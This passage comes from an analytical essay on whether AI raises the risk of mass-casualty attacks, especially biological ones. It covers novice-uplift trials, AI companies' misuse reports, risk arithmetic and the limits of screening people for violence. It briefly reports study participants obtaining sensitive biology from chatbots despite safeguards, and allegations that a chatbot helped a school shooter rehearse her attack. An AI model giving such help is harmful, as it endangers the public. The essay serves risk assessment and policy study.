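Amodei replies that these findings are compatible with a negative correlation between ability and willingness. If an attack takes great ability, the people who succeed will be able, even if able people are rarely willing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 untrained people and ten trained people want to carry out an attack, and that one in 100,000 of the untrained people and one in ten of the trained people would succeed. We would then expect 0.1 successes by untrained people and one by a trained person. About ten in eleven successful attackers would be trained,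 although only about one in a thousand of the willing people are.

This explanation works well for successful attackers, but Gambetta and Hertog counted members, many of whom never carried out an attack. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita has suggested that members might be well educated too because terrorist groups choose the most capable volunteers. If he is right, surveys of members overstate the education of the people who would like to join.

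No recruiter selects lone attackers, so they are a better test of Amodei's claim. Many school shooters are too young to have finished a degree, which alone would make expertise rarer among them than among adults. Only one of the twelve deadliest lone attackers on START's list is known to have had an advanced education, and most mass shooters seem to have planned little.

One exception is James Holmes, a former doctoral student in neuroscience who killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012. His case is evidence that someone can have both scientific training and a wish to kill strangers, but also that such a person may still choose guns. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for lone attackers but doubtful for organised groups. Even in groups, though, a degree in civil engineering provides little of the ability needed to cause an epidemic.

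### Would they use it?

Amodei says the best objection to his argument, which he has rarely seen anyone raise, is that AI might make an attack possible without making anybody want to carry it out. A biological attack could infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It might also take months, even with AI explaining every step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

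He adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although he knows of no new technology that caused the change. This supports the objection, because it suggests that what killers do depends partly on what other killers have done, not just on what is possible. But a single famous biological attack could start a new fashion.

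Amodei thinks that relying on potential attackers' lack of interest would be "very flimsy protection". He points out that some terrorists, such as the 11 September hijackers, are much more patient than the typical mass shooter. He also fears that advances in biology could one day let attackers choose their victims more precisely, which would remove one reason to avoid biological weapons. He expects that somebody will eventually want to kill as many people as possible, and writes that this motive "only has to materialize once".

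That last point is too strong, because most attempts might fail. The reply about patient groups is good, though groups can have their own reasons for restraint, as Islamic State may have had.

The more modest version of Amodei's argument is about cumulative risk. He would bet against an attack as soon as the means become widely available, but he thinks the danger over a few years and millions of people is serious. If the chance of a major attack were 2 per cent a year, it would be about 18 per cent over ten years and 45 per cent over thirty. Nobody has measured the yearly chance, and the objection gives good reason to think it is low, but it would have to be very low for the total to stay small.

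### Trials with beginners

AI models could answer difficult biology questions before anyone knew how much they helped in practice. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems. Active Site, a research organisation, then tested whether this kind of knowledge would help beginners in a real laboratory.

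*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five harmless tasks that together stand in for the process of making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The chatbots had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous answers, so such filters can't explain the results.

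Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. Sixty-nine per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks combined, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

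If a gain of 1.4 times applied separately to each step of a ten-step process, it would multiply the chance of success by about 29. The trial doesn't suggest that gains build up in this way, because the estimate for completing all three core tasks was only 1.3 times. But that estimate is very uncertain too.

The trial also offers some evidence about patience. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions, which shows that many ordinary students will spend 140 hours on unfamiliar laboratory work. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and no reason to fear arrest. Someone planning a massacre would have neither advantage and might be much less stable than the average student.

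AI made a much larger difference in a study of computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult questions and design problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to several chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores. About 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

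The comparison with experts may be unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the beginners had ample time. Some beginners also had experience testing language models. The chatbots often did better alone than the beginners did using them, so people who learned to use them well might gain more than these beginners did.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work needs tacit knowledge, the practical feel gained only by doing it. Danzig thought that Aum failed partly because it lacked this knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and other scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that people take too much reassurance from this need, because the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills. The scientists' view is worth taking seriously because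 they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but that experience isn't a test of what beginners can do.

Another explanation is that the chatbots gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a new analysis of the Active Site trial by SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. One task began with a choice that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who got that far as having chosen correctly, but the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 of them had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked.

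Twelve people completed the task, which is 21 per cent of all 56 but 41 per cent of the 29 who chose correctly. The hands-on part may therefore have been less of an obstacle than the lower figure suggests, though some of those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what beginners could do now.

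A larger benefit in a trial wouldn't increase the number of attacks by the same factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful. This estimate, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, makes sense if much of the risk comes from people who are already skilled, or if most beginners would still fail for other reasons.

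### What AI companies and governments have found

According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling is within the range from the Active Site trial, but tripling is slightly above it.

AI also helps people who already have training. In a 2025 trial of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In 2026 Anthropic tested a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, with similar experts, who averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it. Reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. These trials were small and tested plans on paper, so some of the gains might disappear in a laboratory.

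Later assessments are more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September the company judged that the model's successor, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 still couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

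The September judgement comes close to what Amodei feared, because it concerns people with only basic training. But "meaningfully help" could mean raising the chance of success from one in a million to one in 100,000, and many known chemical weapons would kill dozens of people rather than millions. The judgement is also about what the model could do without safeguards, whereas the company gives direct access only to people it has vetted.

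Other recent tests leave similar gaps. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model had to predict the results of experiments, invent methods in computational biology and carry out simulated laboratory work. These tests measure what the model can do alone, which may matter more as AI takes over whole tasks, but they don't measure how much it helps a beginner. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found that models that had improved at answering biology questions still struggled with a complete DNA design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

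### Attackers who consulted chatbots

Some recent attackers have used chatbots, but in the known cases they used ordinary weapons. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Livelsberger had years of military training, so he is a poor example of AI giving an unskilled person the ability to carry out an attack.

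Guy Edward Bartkus is a better example. He used a chatbot to research explosives before the Palm Springs bombing in May 2025, but he allegedly also had a human partner, so it is hard to know how much the chatbot helped.

The clearest case from 2026 is the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old brother, then five pupils and a teacher at her former school, and then herself. According to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026), plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege in court filings that she had played out the attack dozens of times with ChatGPT and that the chatbot helped her with a gun part. McQue (2026), in *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection*, reports that they also allege OpenAI didn't alert the authorities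 despite internal warnings. A court has yet to decide whether these allegations are true.

If the allegations are right, the chatbot may have strengthened Van Rootselaar's motive more than her ability. People have carried out school shootings for decades without AI, but rehearsing an attack dozens of times with a chatbot could make it feel more normal or keep somebody interested in it for longer. Amodei's argument is about AI giving ability to people who are already willing, but AI might also make more people willing or help them persist. Others might act out a fantasy with a chatbot and go no further, but those people would never appear in a court case.

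### Who asks for dangerous help?

AI companies can see some of what people ask for, and they publish selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was developing guided rockets and missiles, and used Claude in place of human software engineers. It test-fired one rocket, apparently without success.

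In the four cases where people were developing weapons, they already had relevant expertise and equipment. Unlike Amodei's loner, they were organised and capable, and AI was adding to their abilities. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, and a rocket programme is more notable than an angry teenager asking about bombs, so we can't tell from the report what kind of person most often asks for help with violence.

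The same report describes five biological cases, including research on bird flu, relatives of smallpox, and toxins. The cases involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Research that could make a virus more dangerous can also help people develop a vaccine. But Anthropic found it suspicious that researchers had hidden their identities or locations to use its models.

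Outside experts were more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who thought it impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Secrecy can be a sign of such a programme, but scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable might also hide their location to get the best tools for their careers. Anthropic separately looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

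A flagged request is weak evidence that someone wants to hurt people, because filters usually respond to the subject of a request and can't observe the reason for it. Novelists, students, people frightened of an attack and people testing a model's safeguards may all ask alarming questions. The beginners in Zhang and colleagues' study spent hours asking chatbots about sensitive biology because researchers had recruited them to do it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, so most of the blocked requests were presumably harmless.

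A lack of flagged requests isn't reassuring either. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful aim are often not very sophisticated, and that more capable people can disguise their work as normal research. Others may use a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can see what they ask.

Flags sometimes come before an attack. OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account for violent messages in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. To learn how dangerous the average flagged user is, we would need to know how many other people the company banned for similar messages and how many of them went on to hurt anyone.

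## How small would the fraction have to be for wide access to be safe?

If 100 million people could use a mass-destruction capability, the fraction who try each year might have to be below one in 100 million, or even one in several billion, to keep successful attacks very rare. The limit depends on how many of those who try would persist, how often they would succeed, and how many attacks a society will accept. Nobody can show that the real fraction is that small, because too few people have had such capabilities.

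### Calculating the limit

The expected number of successful attacks is four numbers multiplied together:

successful attacks per year = people with access × fraction who try each year × fraction of those who persist × chance that a completed attempt succeeds

To find the largest tolerable fraction, we choose an acceptable number of successful attacks per year and divide it by the other three numbers.

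Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people have access, one in ten of those who try would persist, and one in 100 completed attempts would succeed. If everyone with access tried each year, there would be 100,000 successes a year. To have no more than one success per thousand years on average, the fraction who try must be at most one in 100 million a year. At that limit, an average of one person a year would try, and nearly all who tried would give up or fail.

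If the chance of success rises to 50 per cent, the fraction must be below one in 5 billion, or one attempt every 50 years among the 100 million. The table shows the limit for other invented numbers, always allowing one success per thousand years.

| People with access | Share who persist | Chance of success | Yearly fraction who try must be below |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
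| 1 million | 10% | 50% | 1 in 50 million |
| 100 million | 10% | 0.0001% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 million | 10% | 1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 million | 10% | 50% | 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 million | 100% | 50% | 1 in 50 billion |

For comparison, about one American adult in 19 million commits a mass public shooting each year. If the same fraction of the 100 million tried to use the capability each year and one in ten of them persisted, an attack would succeed about every 190 years if each had a 1 per cent chance of success, and about every four years if each had a 50 per cent chance.

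A limit of one success per thousand years still allows a 3 per cent chance of a successful attack in thirty years, and nearly 10 per cent in a century.

### What a clean record can rule out

Some scientists have had dangerous skills for decades and have hardly ever misused them, but such a record can only show that the fraction is probably below some limit. The rule of three estimates that limit for a record with no attempts. If a fraction p of people try each year, the chance of no attempts in n person-years is (1 − p)^n, which is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. If p were any higher, a record with no attempts would have been less than 5 per cent likely, so 3/n is a reasonable upper limit.

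*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 33,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology could make a known virus, with a plausible range of 4,000 to 100,000. If 33,000 people had been able to do this for 30 years and none had tried to use a virus as a weapon, there would be about a million person-years without an attempt. The upper limit on the rate of attempts would then be about three per million people a year, which would still allow 300 attempts a year among 100 million people. With the low estimate of 4,000 people, the limit would allow 2,500 attempts a year.

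The true number could also be zero, since the rule gives only an upper limit. But the real record is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Righetti estimates how many people have the ability today, and fewer probably had it 30 years ago. Many attempts may have failed without anyone noticing. The public record contains about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year in the country intend to use ricin, which is over 30 times the recorded rate.

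The record of experts is not completely clean either. Participants in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, a Swiss study, knew of one large-scale misuse of research, the anthrax letters of 2001. Counting that attack raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which makes little difference.

To show that the fraction is below one in 100 million, we would need 300 million person-years of access without an attempt. That would take 33,000 scientists about 9,000 years. It would take a hundred million people three years, but they would need to have access before we knew whether it was safe.

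### A published estimate for epidemics

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, has made a full estimate of this kind for one danger. He considers individuals and groups of up to five people who make a virus to start an epidemic, which he defines as one that kills more than 10,000 people. He counts only people who could afford the equipment, and divides them by education.

| Righetti's best guesses | Doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
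|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People who could afford it | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a good laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Of those, could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Of those, would try in a given year | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 100 million |

Righetti ran simulations that allowed for the uncertainty in each number. The median estimate was that 89,000 people could succeed in making a virus, with a 90 per cent range of 23,000 to 405,000. He thinks a release would have about a 20 per cent chance of causing an epidemic. He puts the overall chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year, or about one every 670 years, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year.

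His estimate of laboratory success includes persistence. He looked at how long terrorists and poisoners had spent on their plots, and used data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions as a rough check. He concluded that the number of people still working halves each time the length of the project doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would still be working at three months and 8 per cent at a year. The 10 per cent in the illustration therefore corresponds to a project of about ten months.

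The bottom row of the table is based mostly on judgement. Righetti found about two past plotters with science degrees who might have chosen to cause an epidemic if they could, which suggests a rate of one in 100 million a year. Some of the forecasters he consulted gave answers as high as one in 10,000, though he suspects they misunderstood the question.

He also assumes that people with doctorates are ten times as likely to try as other science graduates, because they know the option exists and have a better chance of succeeding. Amodei suspects they are less likely. There are too few cases to settle this, but if Righetti is right, judging everyone else by how experts behave would overstate the danger.

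Righetti then imagines an AI system that enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. The Active Site trial found no such gain with models from mid-2025. In this scenario, the number of people able to make a virus rises elevenfold, to 981,000, and the chance of an epidemic rises sevenfold, to about 1 per cent a year. The risk rises less than the number of people because the graduates are less willing to attack than the experts, even though he assumes that better odds of success would double the graduates' willingness. To reduce the risk to one epidemic per thousand years, the fraction of capable people who try each year would have to be only about one in 200 million. His own estimates imply roughly one in 20 million.

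### One very hard step

Sandberg and Nelson's model is more abstract. It helps work out who would be responsible for an attack, but it gives no estimate of how likely one is. *Who Should We Fear More* assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so a few are enormously more capable than the rest. An actor's chance of passing each step follows an S-shaped curve. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who can succeed.

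Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in a biological attack is much harder than the others. Nobody can calculate from an organism's design whether it will spread, because that depends mostly on the people and places it reaches. The designer would have to test it under realistic conditions, which Montague thinks is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. He doesn't expect AI to help much, because the missing information isn't in the design. He concludes that only a well-funded programme that intends harm could create a new organism capable of a global catastrophe.

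Sandberg and Nelson also conclude that the culprit would probably be powerful, though Montague reads them as saying that amateurs pose most of the danger and presents his view as a correction. Montague adds a reason to think that the culprit would probably be powerful even if the other steps became easy.

If he is right, wide access could be safe with a much larger willing fraction. In the third row of the first table, a completed attempt has only a one-in-a-million chance of success, and one person in 10,000 could try every year without exceeding the limit. His argument is weaker for organisms that already exist, because they may already have been tested in nature. It also assumes that attackers need to know in advance that their weapon will work. Someone who didn't mind failing could release an untested organism, and Righetti's 20 per cent includes attackers who succeed this way by luck.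 But Montague thinks a truly new organism released without testing would almost certainly fail to spread.

None of these arguments makes large groups or governments any less dangerous. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, by almauroni, reports that Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson have complained that AI companies and biosecurity experts focus too much on lone terrorists using viruses.

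### What forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the overall risk directly. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. They were asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, already three times the limit of one attack per thousand years, though the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by governments.

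The median rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 77 forecasters a similar question for its study of the Active Site trial. By then AI had passed the virology test, so the earlier answers would suggest a median of about 1.5 per cent, but the median was still 0.3 per cent. The two panels were different, and people may have decided the test mattered less once AI had passed it. In either case, forecasts of how much a new AI capability would raise the risk seem unreliable.

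The 77 forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more, which is 200 times as high. After learning that AI had helped beginners in a laboratory less than they expected, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates and nine raised them. The new median was 0.2 per cent. Forecasters had made the opposite error about a written test, on which AI did better than they expected.

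Superforecasters and biosecurity experts disagree most about the worst outcomes. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which both groups estimated the risks from engineered pathogens. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster at 0.8 per cent. For human extinction, the figures were 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent.

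We can't infer from any of these forecasts what fraction of people would be willing to cause mass destruction, because a forecaster who says 0.3 per cent may expect many incapable plotters, a few capable ones, or mainly accidents.

### Which numbers are least certain

Because the formula is a product, an error in any number changes the answer by the same factor. If ten times as many people have access as we thought, the tolerable fraction is ten times smaller. The least certain numbers therefore add the most uncertainty to the answer. The table gives Righetti's 90 per cent ranges.

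| Input | Range | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---:|---:|
| Science graduates who could afford it | 10–40 million | 4 |
| Biology doctorates who could afford it | 40,000–400,000 | 10 |
| Graduates' chance of overcoming practical obstacles | 10–70% | 7 |
| Share of plotters who would persist for a year | 2–30% | 15 |
| Graduates' chance of success in the laboratory | 0.1–4% | 40 |
| Biology doctorates who would try each year | 0.03–3 per million | 100 |
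| Average deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 100 |

By this measure, the numbers of people are known to within a factor of ten, but beginners' chance of success in the laboratory and everyone's willingness to attack are not. Better trials could narrow the range for laboratory success. Righetti expects willingness to be harder to estimate, though governments may have private information about plots. He gives a narrow range of 10 to 40 per cent for the chance that a release causes an epidemic, which may be too narrow because experts split into two camps on whether a suitable virus is already known.

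The ranges also apply only to viruses and today's methods. We don't know how many people could use a technology that nobody has invented yet, or how often they would succeed.

The inputs also affect one another. A tool that cuts a project from a year to a month would raise the chance of success, but it would also stop some people from giving up and might attract others who would never have started. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rises to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

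Using only a best guess for the willing fraction can make the risk look too small. Suppose the fraction is equally likely to be one in 10 million, one in 100 million or one in a billion. The average is about one in 27 million, nearly four times the middle value, and 90 per cent of the expected attempts come from the one-in-10-million case. Even someone who thinks one in a billion is the most likely figure could have good reason to worry about one in 10 million.

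### Why the worst attacks dominate expected deaths

A limit on the number of attacks treats an attack that kills 10,000 people the same as one that kills a billion. We can estimate expected deaths instead, but most of them may come from attacks so rare that none has ever happened.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses earlier research on biological and chemical terrorism, in which attacks ten times as deadly were still about a third as common. Suppose 1,000 attacks killed ten people each, about 316 killed 100 each, and so on up to a single attack that killed 10 million. That one attack would cause more than two-thirds of all the deaths.

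The paper calls this extrapolation "naive". Most past attacks used chemicals or toxins, and a pattern among small poisonings may not hold for global epidemics.

Natural epidemics are probably a better guide, but their average death toll also depends heavily on the largest ones. Most of the sources Righetti compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. If he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the average falls to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Deaths can rise much faster than the number of attacks. When he adds an AI system that can identify more dangerous viruses to his earlier scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1 per cent to 1.3 per cent, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 a year to 52,000.

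The tolerable fraction should therefore be smaller for deadlier weapons, which fits Bostrom's point that a more destructive technology can be harder to use and still threaten civilisation. One attack per thousand years that kills 2.5 million people means an average of 2,500 deaths a year. An attack that killed 1.2 billion, roughly Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, would have to happen only once in 480,000 years to give the same average. In the original illustration, with a 1 per cent chance of success, the tolerable fraction would fall from one in 100 million to one in 48 billion.

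## Can dangerous people be identified before they get access?

If too many people would misuse a capability, a society could try to keep it from them and let everybody else use it. No existing test can pick those people out. Even a test far more accurate than any in use would turn away thousands of harmless applicants for each dangerous one, though the people who passed could still be much less dangerous as a group than the applicants overall.

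### The screening calculation

Suppose ten million people apply for access, ten of them are willing to cause mass destruction, and a test correctly classifies 99 per cent of the willing and 99 per cent of the harmless. The test has a 90 per cent chance of catching all ten. It also flags 1 per cent of the harmless applicants, which is about 100,000 people, so only about one flag in 10,000 is correct.

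A flagged applicant is therefore almost certainly harmless. But the test would work very well as a filter, because only about one in 99 million of those who passed would be willing, compared with one in a million of all applicants. Whether that justifies refusing 100,000 harmless people depends on how much they would lose and how much damage one attacker could do.

The table applies the same test to smaller groups, using invented numbers.

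| Group | People | Willing people expected | Harmless people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General applicants | 10 million | 10 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Specialists, no more willing than average | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| People reported for serious threats, 1 in 100 of them willing | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 1 in 2 |

Screening a smaller group produces fewer mistakes, but each flag becomes more reliable only if people willing to cause mass destruction are more common in that group. If one person in a million is willing, half of the flags will be correct only if the test wrongly flags about one harmless person in a million.

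Adding different tests would help if their errors were unrelated. About 1,000 harmless applicants would still be under suspicion after two such tests and about ten after three. In practice, tests that draw on the same interviews and records would tend to make the same mistakes.

### How well can anyone predict violence?

Real tests are much less accurate than 99 per cent. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. The studies compared patients' scores on 36 risk tools with whether they later committed crimes. For violent crime, the four tools with enough good data had average AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who reoffends than to one who doesn't, so a coin toss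 would have an AUC of 0.5.

In the few studies that reported these figures, the tools flagged 33 to 80 per cent of the patients who went on to commit violent crimes and cleared 55 to 85 per cent of the others. Between 30 and 74 per cent of the patients they flagged went on to commit such crimes. That is far better than one in 10,000, but mainly because violence is common among these patients, about 12 per cent of whom are convicted of another violent offence within two years.

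If one tool achieved the best result on both counts, it would flag 228 of every 1,000 patients, 96 of them correctly. Among the ten million applicants, the same tool would flag eight of the ten willing people and wrongly flag 1.5 million others. Ogonah and colleagues judged that 49 of the 50 studies had a high risk of bias, so even these modest results may be too favourable.

The tools for violent extremism have weaker evidence. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) found 20 studies of six tools, published up to the end of 2021. None assessed people first and then waited to see who became violent. Scores on one tool, the TRAP-18, were strongly related to violence, but the researchers already knew who had attacked. Journalists and police also look much harder for warning signs in the life of someone who has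 killed people. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues think the tools are useful as checklists but shouldn't be the only basis for an important security decision.

There is also no reliable profile of a terrorist. *A Field-Wide Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Putative Risk and Protective Factors* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2019) found that social and demographic characteristics have exceptionally small effects on radicalisation. Radical attitudes are more relevant, but arguably fewer than 1 per cent of people who hold them ever act on them (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2020, *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*).

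Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *The Base Rate Study*, checked how common the supposed warning signs are among ordinary people. They surveyed 2,108 adults online and compared the answers with public records of 125 terrorists who had attacked or planned to attack alone. The terrorists were more likely to have criminal convictions, a diagnosed mental disorder or a history of substance abuse. But the surveyed adults reported more bullying, chronic stress and money problems. Of the 706 who answered the most sensitive questions directly, about 20 per cent had looked at extremist propaganda and 13 per cent had expressed a desire to hurt others.

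Some of those answers may be careless, and news reports about a terrorist often omit problems that a survey would reveal. Still, no single factor separated the two groups, and any rule based on one of these signs would flag many ordinary people.

### Attackers who tell someone

Many attackers reveal their plans, which researchers call "leakage". *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) covers 170 people who carried out mass public shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019. Of these, 79 (46.5 per cent) had told somebody they intended to do harm, but only 35 (about 21 per cent) had mentioned a shooting specifically. They usually told people they knew, such as partners and colleagues. Just two of the 79 told the police and three told a mental health professional.

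Leakage was most common among school shooters, at 12 of 13. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* compared 80 completed attacks with 149 averted ones. Its figures imply that plotters leaked in about 60 per cent of the averted cases and 24 per cent of the completed ones. The rate for completed attacks is much lower than 12 in 13, perhaps because Peterson and colleagues included only shootings that killed at least four people, which reporters investigate more thoroughly. The comparison suggests that leaks help people stop attacks, but it may exaggerate the effect because a plot that nobody talks about is less likely to be recorded as averted.

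Other studies count a wider range of warning signs. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) examined 173 attacks between 2016 and 2020 and found that three-quarters of the attackers had behaved in ways that worried other people. The study had no comparison group, and according to the report, most people who behave like this never attack anyone.

Far less is known about how often harmless people make similar threats. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* describes 77 adolescents whom doctors referred for psychiatric evaluation, over about a year and a half, because they had threatened a school massacre. According to their medical files, 18 per cent clearly intended to carry it out, 26 per cent had made preparations, and 60 per cent had made none. These were only the threats that adults took seriously enough to refer, so real intent was probably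 less common among all such threats.

A vague threat is only weak evidence that someone is an attacker. If 46.5 per cent of attackers and 12.8 per cent of ordinary people express a wish to do harm, a person who expresses one is 3.6 times as likely to be an attacker as a person chosen at random. That raises a one-in-a-million chance to one in 275,000. The two percentages come from different questions, so this is only an illustration. A specific plan is much stronger evidence because few harmless people describe one. If 21 per cent of attackers and one harmless person in 10,000 did, the chance would rise to about one in 490. But a system that responded only to specific plans would miss about four attackers in five.

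Someone preparing a weapon of mass destruction might also be more careful than the average shooter. The man who killed 11 people at a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018 had long posted hateful messages online, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* found that he revealed his intention only about a minute before he attacked. But a project lasting months would give a plotter more chances to reveal the plan by mistake, and in a group, more people might talk.

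### How vetting works in practice

Existing programmes mostly look for known problems rather than trying to calculate anyone's chance of becoming a mass murderer. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons. Officials investigate a candidate's background, review their medical records and interview them. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues have to report signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking, debt or erratic behaviour, and commanders can suspend or remove the person.

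The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of everyone who would have access to dangerous pathogens and toxins on a list of "select agents". It searches government databases for legal grounds for disqualification, including serious crimes, illegal drug use, links to terrorism and past commitment to a mental institution. Laboratories with the most dangerous agents must also assess their own staff and keep monitoring them.

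Airline pilots have a medical examination every six or twelve months, depending mainly on their age. The doctor relies heavily on what the pilot says about their mental health. After the Germanwings crash, European regulators required airlines to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them, and to offer a support programme for pilots in difficulty.

These checks can catch people with a criminal record, an addiction or an illness that others have noticed, but they are much worse at catching people who have a clean record, hide their problems or change after they pass. A search of criminal records would not have stopped Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the anthrax letters, and Andreas Lubitz passed his last medical before his depression returned. Nobody knows how many attacks vetting has prevented, because most of the people it excludes would never have attacked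 anyone.

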